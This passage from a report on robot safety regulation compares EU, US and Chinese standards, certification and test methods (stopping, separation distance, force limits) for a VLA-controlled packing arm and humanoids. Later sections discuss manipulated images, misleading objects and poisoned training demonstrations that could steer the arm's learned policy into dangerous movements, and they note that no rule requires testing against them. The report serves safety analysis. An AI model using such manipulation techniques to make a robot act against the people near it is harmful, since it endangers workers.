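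The standard is voluntary. A customer can make it binding by including it in a purchase contract, but following it doesn't create anything like the EU's presumption of conformity. The new edition also adds guidance on cybersecurity, according to the trade magazine New Equipment Digest. Perlo and colleagues, who reviewed US, EU and UK policy in 2025, see industry-led standards as a way to provide clarity until slower legislation arrives. The United States has relied on such standards for industrial robots for years. The weakness of this approach is that a warehouse can buy an arm from a company that ignored the standard, and authorities may not notice until someone complains or gets hurt.

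Testing companies also sell product certification. UL, a US testing and standards organisation, certifies service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots to its UL 3300 standard. Eastmoney's *Qiyuan Q1 and T1 Obtain Three Robot Certifications* (2026) reported in November that the Chinese company Qiyuan Robotics had obtained UL 3300 certification for its Q1 and T1. The company describes the certificate as the first of its kind for a humanoid. The packing arm belongs to none of these groups, so its manufacturer would use R15.06 instead.

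### FDA review of surgical robots

A surgical robot needs a federal decision before it can be sold in the United States, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it as a medical device. Most surgical robots have reached the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on sale. For a new type of device with low or moderate risk, the manufacturer can request De Novo classification. Devices in the highest risk class generally need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical evidence. In all these procedures, FDA staff review test results supplied by the manufacturer, and the device is not necessarily tested independently.

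Comparing a new robot with an older device works less well when a learned model chooses the new robot's movements. The new robot may have the same arms and instruments as one that only follows the surgeon's hands, but it can make movements that no surgeon commanded. If that difference raises different questions of safety and effectiveness, the manufacturer must use a procedure other than 510(k).

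Makers of connected medical devices must also give the FDA evidence about cybersecurity, under section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Among other things, they must have processes that provide reasonable assurance that the device is secure. The section doesn't prescribe a test with manipulated images, but FDA reviewers can ask a manufacturer for more evidence. No US agency has that power over the packing arm before it goes on sale.

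### China's robot certificate

Several Chinese government departments launched China Robot (CR) certification in 2016. The certification is voluntary, according to *Chinese Robot Obtains a Global "Safety Pass"* (Hu, 2026), a newspaper article about a robot that had just received it. Manufacturers apply for the certificate, and an approved centre tests the product.

*A Full Check-up before Robots Start Work* (Xu, Fang and Liu, 2026) describes the tests at a Shanghai institute that certifies robots. Every robot must pass tests of product safety and electromagnetic compatibility, which means it neither causes nor suffers harmful electrical interference. The manufacturer can then choose graded assessments in four further areas: reliability, information security, functional safety and intelligence. Two robots can therefore both have CR certificates even though only one has been assessed for information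 security. A buyer has to ask which optional grades the packing arm holds to find out whether anyone examined its protective stop or its defences against intruders.

Hu describes certification more favourably, using the example of the Genie G2, a robot from the Chinese company AgiBot that inspects tablets and sorts parts alongside people in electronics factories. The G2 holds a CR certificate, and the German testing company TÜV Rheinland issued certificates for the EU and US markets. Hu writes that the robot had to meet requirements for electrical, mechanical and functional safety and for cybersecurity before it could be certified. That may be true of the three certificates together, but Xu and colleagues list functional safety and information security as optional under CR. Hu also writes that TÜV Rheinland awards the CE mark, but under EU law the mark is the manufacturer's own statement.

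Such certificates have commercial value. China exported robots worth $1.74 billion in 2025, about 52 per cent more than the year before, according to the Ministry of Commerce's *Technical Guide for Export Goods* (2026). Hu reports that some Chinese manufacturers had earlier lost time on foreign orders because their robots failed requirements on mechanical guarding, data storage or radio equipment. None of these requirements covers the action policy, so the incentive to pass foreign assessments does little to encourage manufacturers to test it.

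China also has compulsory certification, but only for products in an official catalogue. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Regulations on Compulsory Product Certification* (2009, amended in 2022) require these products to have a certificate and a mark before they leave the factory, go on sale or enter the country. China's voluntary robot certificate suggests that the catalogue doesn't include complete robots as a class, though it could still cover individual components.

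An industrial arm in China may nevertheless have to meet a binding safety standard. Mandatory national standards there have the prefix GB, and recommended ones have GB/T. *Excellent Products of Dongguan* (Tan and Zhou, 2026), a draft quality standard for industrial robots from a manufacturing city in the south, cites the national safety requirements for such robots as GB 11291.1, the mandatory form. A mandatory standard obliges the manufacturer to comply, but it doesn't by itself require an outside test. This obligation may be changing. In October 2026 the market regulator published new standards for robots in industrial environments, and *A Batch of National Standards Published* (Li Jingjing, 2026) lists them separately from the mandatory standards in the same batch.

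### The first national standards for humanoids

That batch also contained China's first six national standards for humanoid robots. All six are recommended standards and take effect on 1 April 2027, according to Anhuinews' *Anhui Takes an Active Part in Developing China's First National Standards* (2026). Five set technical requirements, in a general part and in parts on perception, planning, motion control and manipulation. The perception part is numbered GB/T 48317.2—2026, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026), and the "T" confirms that it is voluntary. The batch also included mandatory standards on other subjects, such as pressure cookers.

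Beijing Daily's *From Talking Past Each Other to One Common Yardstick* (2026) gives some of the figures, with explanations from E Lei, who is in charge of standards at the centre that led the drafting of the motion-control part:

| What the standards measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Walking speed close to people | At most 0.5 metres per second (suggested) |
| Updates of the robot's information about its own joints and posture | At least 200 per second |
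| Time to compute a whole-body movement | At most 20 milliseconds |
| Success in grasping rigid objects with one arm | At least 90 per cent |
| Success in grasping objects that deform or break easily | At least 85 per cent |
| Accuracy in extracting and combining information | At least 95 per cent |

Of these figures, only the speed near people directly concerns injury. The others mainly measure competence, which E describes as a minimum that the industry agreed on after long discussion with manufacturers and users. A humanoid that grasps a knife perfectly every time can still injure someone with it. The Beijing Daily article mentions no test in which someone manipulates the robot's images or instructions.

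The sixth standard, on a simulation platform, could make such tests easier. It sets out a common platform and methods so that results are reproducible, as Sina Tech's *First National Standards for Humanoid Robots Published* (2026) explains. An assessor could add manipulated images to a simulated scene at little cost and without putting anyone in the robot's way. Fixed scenes make companies' results comparable, but companies can also prepare for them, and an attacker can choose others. Drafting has also begun on a series of national test-method standards for humanoids, according to Securities Times' *Drafting Begins on National Test-Method Standards for Humanoid Robots*.

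### Mandatory standards in preparation

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology is now planning binding standards too. Its *Public Notice on Nine Mandatory National Standard Projects* (2026) invites comments from 3 to 9 December 2026. The projects are proposals to start writing standards, so there is no binding text yet. *China Plans a Standard for the Ethical Design of Humanoid Robots* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) lists three of the nine, which cover the ethical design, electrical safety and mechanical safety of humanoids.

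The ethics project is the only one whose planned content they describe. Much of it concerns privacy and emotional dependence. For example, a robot would have to remind users that it is a machine and have a single control that turns off its emotional mode. One rule would govern movement directly by requiring a user to confirm intimate physical contact before the robot makes it. If the final standard keeps this rule, an assessor could reasonably test whether a manipulated instruction can pass for the user's confirmation, but the published outline doesn't require that test.

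Two other Chinese initiatives are broader and less binding. The industry ministry's draft guideline of August 2026 proposes at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, including standards for capability testing and safety governance, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). On 30 November the science ministry issued ethical guidelines for research and development on intelligent robots. They call for ways for people to intervene, take over control and stop a robot, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026), which doesn't mention any test or certificate to show that these safeguards work.

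Almost all of this activity concerns humanoids, which the industry ministry's draft defines partly by their human-like form. The packing arm does not have this form, so the new humanoid standards would not apply to it even if it ran the same VLA model as a humanoid.

The table compares the packing arm's position with that of the other robots. In the last column, "no specific test" means the rules described here do not expressly require one, though a general duty to control risks may still apply.

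| Jurisdiction and robot | Who assesses | Is it mandatory? | Must anyone test manipulated inputs to the action policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, packing arm | The manufacturer | Yes, before sale | No specific test |
| US, packing arm | The employer at the workplace; the manufacturer and integrator if they follow R15.06 | The employer's duties are; R15.06 is not | No specific test in OSHA's rules |
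| US, surgical robot | The FDA, from the manufacturer's evidence | Yes, before sale | No specific test in section 524B; the FDA can ask for evidence |
| China, packing arm | The manufacturer; a test centre for CR certification | CR is voluntary; the cited safety standard has a mandatory code | Not among the tests that CR requires |
| China, humanoid | The manufacturer; a test centre for CR certification | CR and the six standards are voluntary; mandatory standards are at the proposal stage | Not among the published measures |

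## Tests of stopping, speed, distance and force

Most of the safety tests for the packing arm come from ISO 10218, which is also the basis for the American standard R15.06. ISO 10218 relies on ISO 13849-1, a general standard for the parts of a machine's control system that protect people. The tests cover how reliably the arm stops, how fast it moves, how close it may come to a person and how hard it may press against one.

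### How a safety function gets its performance level

ISO 13849-1 grades the chain of parts that performs a safety function, such as an emergency stop, by how rarely the chain fails dangerously. Ding and colleagues describe the calculation, which starts from four properties of the circuit.

The architecture category describes how the circuit responds to faults. Categories B and 1 have a single channel, so one fault can disable the stop. Category 2 adds a regular automatic check of that channel. A category 3 circuit keeps working after any single fault, usually because it has two channels. A category 4 circuit must also keep working if undetected faults accumulate.

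The mean time to dangerous failure describes the quality of the parts in each channel. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the safety function unable to protect people. For example, a contactor (a heavy-duty electrical switch) that welds shut is dangerous because it keeps the motors powered, while one that jams open stops the robot and only interrupts production. Makers of electronic parts usually state a failure rate directly. Contactors wear out with use, so engineers start from the number of switching cycles after which a tenth of them have failed, then adjust for the share of failures that are dangerous and how often the machine will operate the contactor.

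Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the system detects by itself. For example, an emergency stop button can have two contacts that should always be in the same state. If one fails and their states differ, the safety controller stops the machine before the other fails too.

Overheating or a voltage surge can disable both channels of a circuit at once. To limit these common-cause failures, a designer scores the circuit against a list of precautions and needs at least 65 points. If each of two contactors fails dangerously once in a million hours, and a tenth of those failures have a shared cause, the pair fails from shared causes alone about once in ten million hours, even though two independent failures would almost never coincide.

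From these properties engineers calculate the function's PFHD, which determines its performance level:

| Performance level | PFHD (per hour) | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| a | At least 10⁻⁵ and below 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | At least 3 × 10⁻⁶ and below 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 330,000 hours |
| c | At least 10⁻⁶ and below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million hours |
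| d | At least 10⁻⁷ and below 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| e | Below 10⁻⁷ | More than 10 million hours |

A PL d safety function that runs continuously fails dangerously about once in 110 to 1,100 years. Among 10,000 robots at the higher failure rate, one would have such a failure about every four days. The failure injures someone only if a person needs the function before anyone notices the fault.

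To rate a whole chain, engineers add up the PFHD values of its parts, because a dangerous failure in any part disables the function. Ding and colleagues give the values for the Siemens emergency stop design:

| Stage | Parts | PFHD (per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Emergency stop button | 0.91 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Evaluation | Input module, safety controller and output module | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction | Two contactors that cut the power | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ |
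| Whole chain | | 7.36 × 10⁻⁹ |

The chain is estimated to fail dangerously about once in 136 million hours, well within PL e. For the same hardware, the method in IEC 62061, a parallel standard with its own grades, gives the contactors a PFHD of 7.30 × 10⁻⁹, five times the first method's figure, and the whole chain 1.24 × 10⁻⁸. Both results fall within the top grade, but the gap shows that a PFHD is an estimate, calculated from component data and assumptions rather than observed over millions of hours of operation.

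The calculation covers random hardware failures. ISO 13849-1 deals with programming mistakes separately, through rules on how engineers specify, write and test safety software. Neither method covers recognition errors by an action policy, such as classifying a knife as a tea towel.

### Robot classes and safety functions in ISO 10218:2025

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 generally required PL d for a robot's safety functions, whatever the robot's size. The 2025 edition divides robots into two classes, as Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues explain in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026). A Class I robot has an arm with a mass of at most 10 kilograms, exerts at most 50 newtons and moves no faster than 250 millimetres per second. A robot that exceeds any of these limits is in Class II. Safety functions need PL d in Class II but only PL b in Class I, which allows a failure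 rate up to ten times higher.

The packing arm is in Class II unless its manufacturer accepts that it will take four seconds to move an item one metre. A very weak arm could be in Class I and still be dangerous, because Part 1 of the standard covers the robot before anyone integrates it into a workplace. A force of 50 newtons, which is a gentle push from a padded arm, causes a serious injury if the arm is holding a knife. The integrator is responsible for dealing with the knife under Part 2.

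Part 2 is well suited to that job in one respect, because its 2025 edition covers the "robot application", which includes the workpieces and the task program. The 2011 edition concentrated on the "robot system", which meant the robot, its gripper and other equipment. The 2025 edition also drops the term "collaborative robot", on the grounds that no robot is safe to work beside in general; whether people can share a space with it depends on what it is doing there. The list of tasks that the integrator must consider in the risk assessment has grown from 10 to 22 and now includes software integration and changes to the application.

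Part 2 also assigns a default performance level (PL) to each safety function. *The new standards for industrial robots*, an IBF Solutions article by Matthias Umbreit, a member of the ISO robotics committee, lists PL c for an emergency stop and PL d for a protective stop, such as one that a scanner triggers. The emergency stop has the lower level because it works only if someone notices the danger and reaches the button, so the standards treat it as a supplement to automatic protection. A designer can depart from the defaults after a more thorough risk assessment. Umbreit calls the annex that lists them informative, while Hartmann and colleagues call it normative, meaning binding. In either case, the designer has to justify any departure.

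Several monitored functions are new or more precisely defined in the 2025 edition:

- Speed monitoring continuously checks that the robot stays below a set limit. In reduced-speed operation the limit can be no higher than 250 millimetres per second.
- Monitored standstill lets the motors stay powered while the safety system checks that the arm does not move.
- Stopping-time and stopping-distance limiting keep the robot to speeds from which it can stop within a set time or distance.
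- Software and dynamic limits confine the arm to a defined space, which can change during operation.
- A restart interlock prevents the robot from starting again by itself after a stop.

If a robot lacks the two stopping limits, its manufacturer must measure how long and how far it travels before it stops. The measurements cover 33, 66 and 100 per cent of maximum speed, payload and reach, since a heavily loaded, outstretched arm is harder to stop. Manufacturers must also show that the structure is strong enough, with a safety factor of 1.25 in static tests and 1.1 in dynamic tests.

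A verification table in Part 1 links each design requirement to suitable checks, such as inspection, measurement, a practical test or a review of the risk assessment. The table has grown from eight pages to nearly nineteen and is now only guidance, although the main text still obliges the manufacturer to verify every requirement. An assessor can use the table to trace each requirement to a piece of evidence. However, Hartmann and colleagues' detailed comparison includes no requirement about how a learned model chooses the arm's movements.

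### Robots outside the standard

ISO 10218 covers industrial robots in ordinary manufacturing environments. It excludes medical robots, military and police robots, robots that lift or carry people, and consumer products. CEN's *EN ISO 10218-1:2025* (2025) also excludes situations "when the public, all ages or non-working adults have access". The packing arm would therefore fall outside the standard if a supermarket installed it at the checkout, even if its hardware and model were unchanged. The standard also excludes some industrial settings, including explosive atmospheres and applications with special hygiene requirements, so an arm that packs fresh food might need additional standards.

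Other standards fill some of these gaps. ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, including mobile servant robots that fetch and carry in homes. IEC 80601-2-77 covers robotic surgical equipment, the IEC 60335 series covers household appliances, and ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks. Part 2 of ISO 10218 excludes mounting a robot arm on a mobile platform, so a manufacturer that puts the packing arm on wheels has to combine several standards. It also has to assess the hazards that arise only when the arm and platform are joined, such as tipping over while the arm is extended.

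### A presumption of conformity until January 2027

Both parts of the 2025 edition are harmonised standards only under the old Machinery Directive. They gained this status on 7 September 2026, when *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) cited them in the Official Journal. The same decision repeals the directive's list of harmonised standards from 20 January 2027, the day the Machinery Regulation replaces the directive. The presumption of conformity will therefore last about four and a half months.

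Nineteen months passed between the standards' publication in February 2025 and their citation, mainly because of a copyright dispute. In March 2024 the European Court of Justice ruled in the Malamud case that the public must have access to harmonised standards, which form part of EU law. ISO and its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC, went to court to protect their copyright, and the European standards organisations stopped submitting international standards for citation. IBF Solutions' *Current developments regarding ISO and IEC standards in the EU Official Journal* reports that the European organisations resumed submitting ISO standards in October 2025 after a settlement. Umbreit knew of no negative technical assessment of the robot standards, so the delay should not count against their quality.

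A robot arm that goes on sale in December 2026 can benefit from the presumption of conformity, but one that goes on sale in February 2027 can do so only if the European Commission has cited the standards again under the regulation. In April 2026 the Commission described its first list of standards under the regulation as a priority. In September CEN's *Harmonized standards in support of the Machinery Regulation* (2026) announced a webinar on the next steps in comparing the old standards with the new law.

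According to NSAI, Ireland's national standards body, the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 became a harmonised standard under the directive in 2024, and that citation ends with the rest of the list. A disagreement over ISO 12100, the general risk assessment standard that ISO 10218 requires robot makers to follow, is also unresolved. France told the European Commission's expert group that a draft revision would allow alternatives where fixed or interlocked guards are impractical, although the regulation requires physical barriers. Participants agreed that the draft needed to be brought into line with the regulation. The outcome could affect robots that work without fences, because they rely on alternatives to guards.

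### Speed and separation monitoring

Speed and separation monitoring is one way to protect the packer without a fence. It keeps the arm far enough away that it can always stop before reaching the packer. The scanner measures the distance between them, and the safety controller slows or stops the arm if that distance becomes too short for its current speed. The formulas for the minimum distance come from ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification for collaborative robots, and are now in a binding annex to Part 2 of ISO 10218.

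The required distance is the sum of the person's travel, the robot's travel before it reacts, the robot's travel while it brakes, and margins:

$$S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + d_s + C$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's speed towards the robot and $v_r$ is the robot's speed towards the person. $T_r$ is the time before the robot starts to brake, $T_s$ is the braking time and $d_s$ is the distance the robot travels while braking. The margins $C$ allow for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot, and for how far a hand can reach into the protected area before the sensor detects it.

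Suppose the packer walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards the packer at 1.0 metre per second. The arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop, travelling 0.15 metres as it stops. The margins are 0.20 metres.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| Robot's travel before it reacts | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
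| Robot's travel while braking | Measured | 0.15 |
| Margins | Set by the integrator | 0.20 |
| Required distance | | 1.09 |

More than half of the distance comes from the person's movement, so the arm's reaction and braking times matter even when its braking distance is short. If the arm moves at 0.25 metres per second and brakes with the same deceleration, the required distance falls to about 0.51 metres. A packer who normally stands 0.6 metres away could therefore work beside the slow arm but would repeatedly cause the fast one to stop.

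The walking speed of 1.6 metres per second is a convention. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning protective devices, uses this value for a walking person and 2.0 metres per second for a reaching hand or arm. With the higher value, the example distance becomes 1.25 metres. Someone who runs or lunges can exceed both speeds, so the calculation does not rule out contact.

A controller can also use the formula the other way round, to find the highest speed the arm may have at its current distance from the person. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give this version:

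$$v_{max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (a_s T_r)^2 + 2a_s(d - C)} - a_s T_r - v_h$$

where $a_s$ is the robot's braking rate and $d$ is the current distance. In their set-up the person approaches at 1.6 metres per second, the reaction time is 0.15 seconds, the arm brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared and the margin is 0.25 metres. The arm may then move at about 0.56 metres per second when the person is one metre away and at 0.13 when the person is 0.6 metres away. At 0.49 metres it must be stationary.

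This caution greatly reduces output. Parma and colleagues simulated a robot picking and placing objects for 15,000 seconds near a person whose movements they had recorded. Under the standard method, the arm averaged 15 per cent of its planned speed and completed 41 laps. A controller that used the person's measured acceleration to predict the closest approach, and could swerve out of the way, completed 994. But it strayed far from its planned path, so the arm could hit nearby equipment or surprise the worker. Another version that could also slow down, and swerved only within limits, reduced the average path error by 63 per cent.

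Manufacturers therefore have a commercial reason to replace fixed, pessimistic assumptions with live predictions. Those predictions are only as accurate as the sensors that track the person. Parma and colleagues used a camera to follow 18 points on the body and a radar sensor to check the operator's position. Anyone assessing such a system has to examine how the tracking fails as well as how quickly the arm brakes.

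The calculation also depends on measuring the distance from the right place. If the packing arm holds a knife with a 20-centimetre blade, the nearest dangerous point may be 20 centimetres beyond the gripper. A safety controller set up for the bare gripper would omit that length, which is enough to use up all the margins in the illustrative case.

### Power and force limiting

Power and force limiting lets the arm touch people but limits how hard. It suits jobs such as packing, where the worker and the arm constantly reach into the same box. ISO 10218 distinguishes two kinds of contact. In quasi-static contact, the arm traps part of the body against something and the person cannot pull away. In transient contact, the arm hits a part of the body that is free to recoil.

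ISO/TS 15066 set limits for 29 points on the body, based on the force and pressure at which people begin to feel pain. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition retains the values in an informative annex, to which the binding text refers. These are the values for three body regions:

| Body region | Force when trapped | Pressure when trapped | Force on impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 newtons | 110 newtons per cm² | No permitted value |
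| Chest (pressure at the breastbone) | 140 newtons | 120 newtons per cm² | 280 newtons |
| Hands and fingers (pressure at the tip of the index finger) | 140 newtons | 300 newtons per cm² | 280 newtons |

The limit is higher for impacts because they are brief. The specification gives no impact limit for the face, and the 2025 edition requires a specific risk assessment for contact with the face or head. If an arm works at the height of a seated packer's head, the integrator would probably have to prevent such contact by other means.

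To test an application, the integrator identifies where the arm could hit or trap someone, then runs the arm into an instrument at each of those points. A spring in the instrument imitates the stiffness of the relevant body part, and a layer of soft material imitates the tissue over it. The spring is softer for the chest (25 newtons per millimetre) than for the hand (75). The instrument records the force over time, and a pressure-sensitive sheet shows how it is distributed over the contact area. A new clause in Part 2 requires these measurements, which Hartmann and colleagues expect to lengthen commissioning and raise costs.

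Designers can estimate a permissible speed before they build anything. ISO/TS 15066 treats the collision as two masses with a spring between them. If all the energy of the impact goes into compressing the spring, the highest permissible speed is

$$v = \frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \mu = \left(\frac{1}{m_H} + \frac{1}{m_R}\right)^{-1}$$

where $F$ is the force limit, $k$ the stiffness of the body part, $m_H$ its effective mass and $m_R$ the effective mass of the robot. For example, take an arm with 20 kilograms of moving parts and a one-kilogram load. The specification counts half of the moving parts plus the load, which makes 11 kilograms. With its values of 40 kilograms for the chest and 0.6 for a hand, the arm may hit the chest at up to 0.60 metres per second and the hand at up to 1.36. The hand tolerates a faster impact mainly because it is light and moves away. If either contact is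 possible, the lower speed applies.

The estimate covers force but not pressure, which also depends on the shape of whatever touches the person. Suppose the arm presses one centimetre of a fairly blunt knife edge, 0.1 millimetres wide, against a fingertip with a force of 5 newtons. The contact area is 0.01 square centimetres, so the pressure is 500 newtons per square centimetre. That is well over the pressure limit, even though the force is less than a twentieth of the force limit. ISO 10218 therefore calls for rounded edges, larger contact surfaces and soft materials. These measures work for the arm and the gripper, but not for a kitchen knife that a customer has ordered, because the knife has to stay sharp.

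Choosing the test points also takes judgement. Hartmann and colleagues point out that integrators select them from experience, and suggest using simulations to find where force or pressure is likely to be highest. For a conventional robot, this search is manageable because the programmed path shows which surfaces the arm passes and at what speed. An arm controlled by a VLA model has no fixed path, so the integrator would have to test the worst positions within its whole reach or restrict where it can go.

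### Stopping a walking humanoid

All these methods depend on a machine that can stop safely. In August 2026 Ding and colleagues examined how far the methods apply to a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot that had to carry small cubes between two workstations beside a conveyor. The workspace measured 3 by 1.5 metres, and the team guarded its one open side with a light curtain, a row of beams that triggers a stop when a person breaks one. A certified safety controller received the curtain's signal and sent the stop command to the robot over a wireless link designed for safety messages.

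Up to that point the equipment was conventional. In the Siemens reference design, two contactors then cut the power. The G1 set-up had no contactors, because cutting the power makes a walking humanoid fall. The robot had to finish any step it had begun and stand still while its balancing controller kept it upright. Software on the robot's ordinary computer, which was not safety-rated, received the wireless message, and the manufacturer's own balancing controller had no PFHD. Without that value in the sum, the chain as a whole could not be rated, although its detection and evaluation stages could.

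Once a robot arm has stopped and its brakes are on, it stays stopped without power or computation. A standing humanoid depends on continued control, so however reliable its stop switch is, a software fault, a lost sensor signal or a push can still bring it down after a successful stop. An abrupt stop may also upset its balance. Stopping takes longer in the middle of a step than with both feet on the ground, because the robot first has to put its foot down.

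Ding and colleagues estimated how long each stage of a stop takes:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the person | 11 milliseconds |
| Input module | 4 to 10 milliseconds |
| Safety controller | 15 to 40 milliseconds |
| Wireless message | 30 to 39 milliseconds; at most 192 before the robot treats the link as lost |
| Reception on the robot | 5 to 20 milliseconds |
| Robot comes to a balanced standstill | 0.3 to 1.0 seconds |

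The estimated worst case is about 1.1 seconds, nearly all of it in the part that nobody can certify. That total uses the measured delay of the wireless link. With the longest delay that the system tolerates, the times in the table add up to almost 1.3 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers about 1.8 metres in the shorter time and 2.0 metres in the longer one. ISO 13855 requires the light curtain to be at least that far from the hazard, plus an allowance for reaching through the beams. Both distances are longer than the shorter side of the workspace, and the robot may also be walking towards the person.

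The published stopping trials covered only the loss of communication. The team interrupted the connection in four ways, three times each, and every time the robot reached a stable standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds without falling. These results are encouraging evidence that the design works, but twelve trials are far too few to support a failure rate such as one in a million hours. The slowest stop also took longer than the 1.1 seconds used in the team's distance calculation. The team left a full set of stopping distances and the rate of unnecessary stops to a later study.

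If a humanoid relies on a learned balancing controller to carry out its protective stop, that controller is arguably ensuring a safety function under the Machinery Regulation. On the broad reading of "self-evolving", the humanoid would then need assessment by a notified body. The packing arm would not, even though its VLA model is far more versatile.

### What the tests assume about the action policy

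Tests of speed, stopping and distance depend very little on the model that steers the arm, because the safety controller monitors the actual motion and enforces the same limit whatever produced the command. A tester can replace the VLA model with a short program that drives the arm at full speed towards a person-shaped dummy. If the arm stops in time, the result also holds for the VLA model, as long as the load and the arm's position make stopping no harder than in the test.

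The action policy affects whether that condition about the load is met. Whoever sets the speed limit, protective distance and contact points relies on a risk assessment that assumes known tasks and objects. A conventional robot's task program fixes both, but the packing arm's tasks and objects depend on what the worker says and what the camera shows. If the policy picks up an item heavier than any in the stopping tests, the arm may travel further before it stops. If it picks up a sharper one, the pressure measurements no longer apply. In both cases, the safety controller can enforce the wrong limit even when it works perfectly.

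The standard tests cover less the more an integrator relies on the policy to handle knives carefully. The integrator can reduce this dependence by designing for the most dangerous object the gripper could hold, or by physically separating dangerous goods so that the arm cannot reach the knives while someone is nearby.

Even the PFHD calculation contains an assumption about behaviour. Contactors wear with each switching cycle, so the engineer calculates their failure rate from how often they are expected to operate. A policy that keeps moving the arm too close to the packer triggers many more stops than planned. If each stop switches the contactors and stops are ten times as frequent as expected, the contactors reach the end of their rated life in a tenth of the expected time. The integrator can detect this by counting stops in operation, but the PFHD figure in the technical file remains the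 one calculated before the robot went on sale.

Each test also covers a single event, such as one stop, one approach or one contact, and a stationary arm counts as safe. A stopped arm may still be holding a blade where the packer is about to reach. Similarly, Ding and colleagues mention that the humanoid may leave an object in an uncertain position if a stop interrupts its grasp. The tests do not track an object after the gripper releases it, so they would not detect a hot package left within the packer's reach.

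## What the rules ask of the learned model and its security

Several essential requirements in the Machinery Regulation cover the whole control system, not just the stopping, speed and force that are tested, and one of them mentions malicious people. The AI Act goes further and names particular attacks on learned models. But none of the rules that apply to the packing arm expressly requires its manufacturer to test the action policy with manipulated images or instructions, or sets a failure rate that the policy must stay below.

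### Behaviour that the manufacturer can foresee

The general principles in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation require manufacturers to include in their risk assessment any hazards that may arise later in a machine's life from an "intended evolution" of its self-evolving behaviour, if they can foresee those hazards when the machine goes on sale. A recital extends the assessment to software updates that the manufacturer already plans. A company that intends to retrain the packing arm's VLA model every few months on new goods must therefore consider the effects of retraining before it sells the first arm.

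This principle does little about attacks. A manipulated image changes the robot's movement without changing the model, so no behaviour has evolved, intended or otherwise. The ordinary duty to identify hazards is more useful because it doesn't depend on the disputed term "self-evolving" and extends to "foreseeable abnormal situations". These could include a doctored camera image or an innocent source of confusion, such as a box of knives with a photograph of a tea towel on the lid.

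The essential requirements are mandatory, but the general principles also contain an exception. If the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the manufacturer only has to come as close to it as possible. This exception concerns what the whole machine can achieve, so it does little to help a robot maker who argues that no known method makes a VLA model immune to manipulated images. If a fence or a closed knife compartment would protect the packer, the manufacturer can't justify leaving it out by pointing to the weaknesses of neural networks.

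### Malicious attempts against the control system

Section 1.2.1 of the annex is the requirement that applies most directly to the action policy. It covers control systems, and the VLA model very likely counts as one because it decides where the packing arm moves. A control system must withstand both intended and unintended outside influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a danger.

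The duty applies "where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks", and a recital limits it to proportionate measures that protect safety. How much a manufacturer must do therefore depends on who can get near the robot. If a packing arm works in a locked warehouse with a dozen employees, its maker could argue that nobody is likely to plant a misleading picture. The argument is weaker if customers' returned parcels pass under the camera, because any customer can put a picture in front of it. It also weakens as researchers publish more attacks on VLA models, since a manufacturer can hardly call a well-known method unforeseeable.

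The requirement doesn't name a test method or a pass mark, so assessors could justify asking for different evidence. One might accept a written argument that the safety controller would contain any wrong movement. Another might require the arm to handle a thousand manipulated images without bringing a blade near a dummy. The packing arm's manufacturer does its own assessment, so it would decide which evidence is enough.

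Section 1.2.1 also provides that errors in the control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations. It is debatable whether a learned model that misclassifies a knife as a towel has made an error in its logic, because the network has computed exactly what its weights specify. If such a mistake counts, the requirement allows no dangerous errors, however rare. A manufacturer would then have to ensure that a wrong movement does no harm, because making the model more accurate would not be enough.

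Another provision prohibits changes to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, whether the machine or an operator makes them, and expressly includes changes during the machine's learning phase. This is the closest Annex III comes to addressing the manipulation of training data. The provision fits a robot that learns while it works, for example from a worker correcting its grip, and that someone could deliberately teach to act dangerously. It fits less well when someone corrupted the demonstrations months earlier at the company that trained the model, because the finished machine did not yet have settings to change.

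The rules set extra requirements for machines with self-evolving behaviour that are designed for varying levels of autonomy. One is that the control system must not make the machine act "beyond its defined task and movement space". Engineers can enforce the movement space with the software limits in ISO 10218, but the task is harder to enforce. If the manufacturer defines the packing arm's task as packing whatever the worker names, carrying a knife past the worker is part of the task, even when the worker asked for a towel. An assessor could test a narrower definition, such as carrying blades only when nobody is within reach, but the manufacturer writes the definition.

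These machines must also, where relevant, communicate their planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, including "what it is going to do and why". If a manipulated image changed which object an arm chose, an announcement such as "picking up a knife" would give the packer a chance to step back. But a VLA model that turns images directly into movements may have no plan to announce, and the same image could cause a separate program to describe the scene incorrectly.

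Investigators may also lack evidence after an accident. Machines in this group must record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for a year, but only for software-based systems that ensure a safety function. The packing arm's action policy has no such function, so this provision does not require the manufacturer to store the camera images that led to a dangerous movement.

### Whether a misleading object is "corruption"

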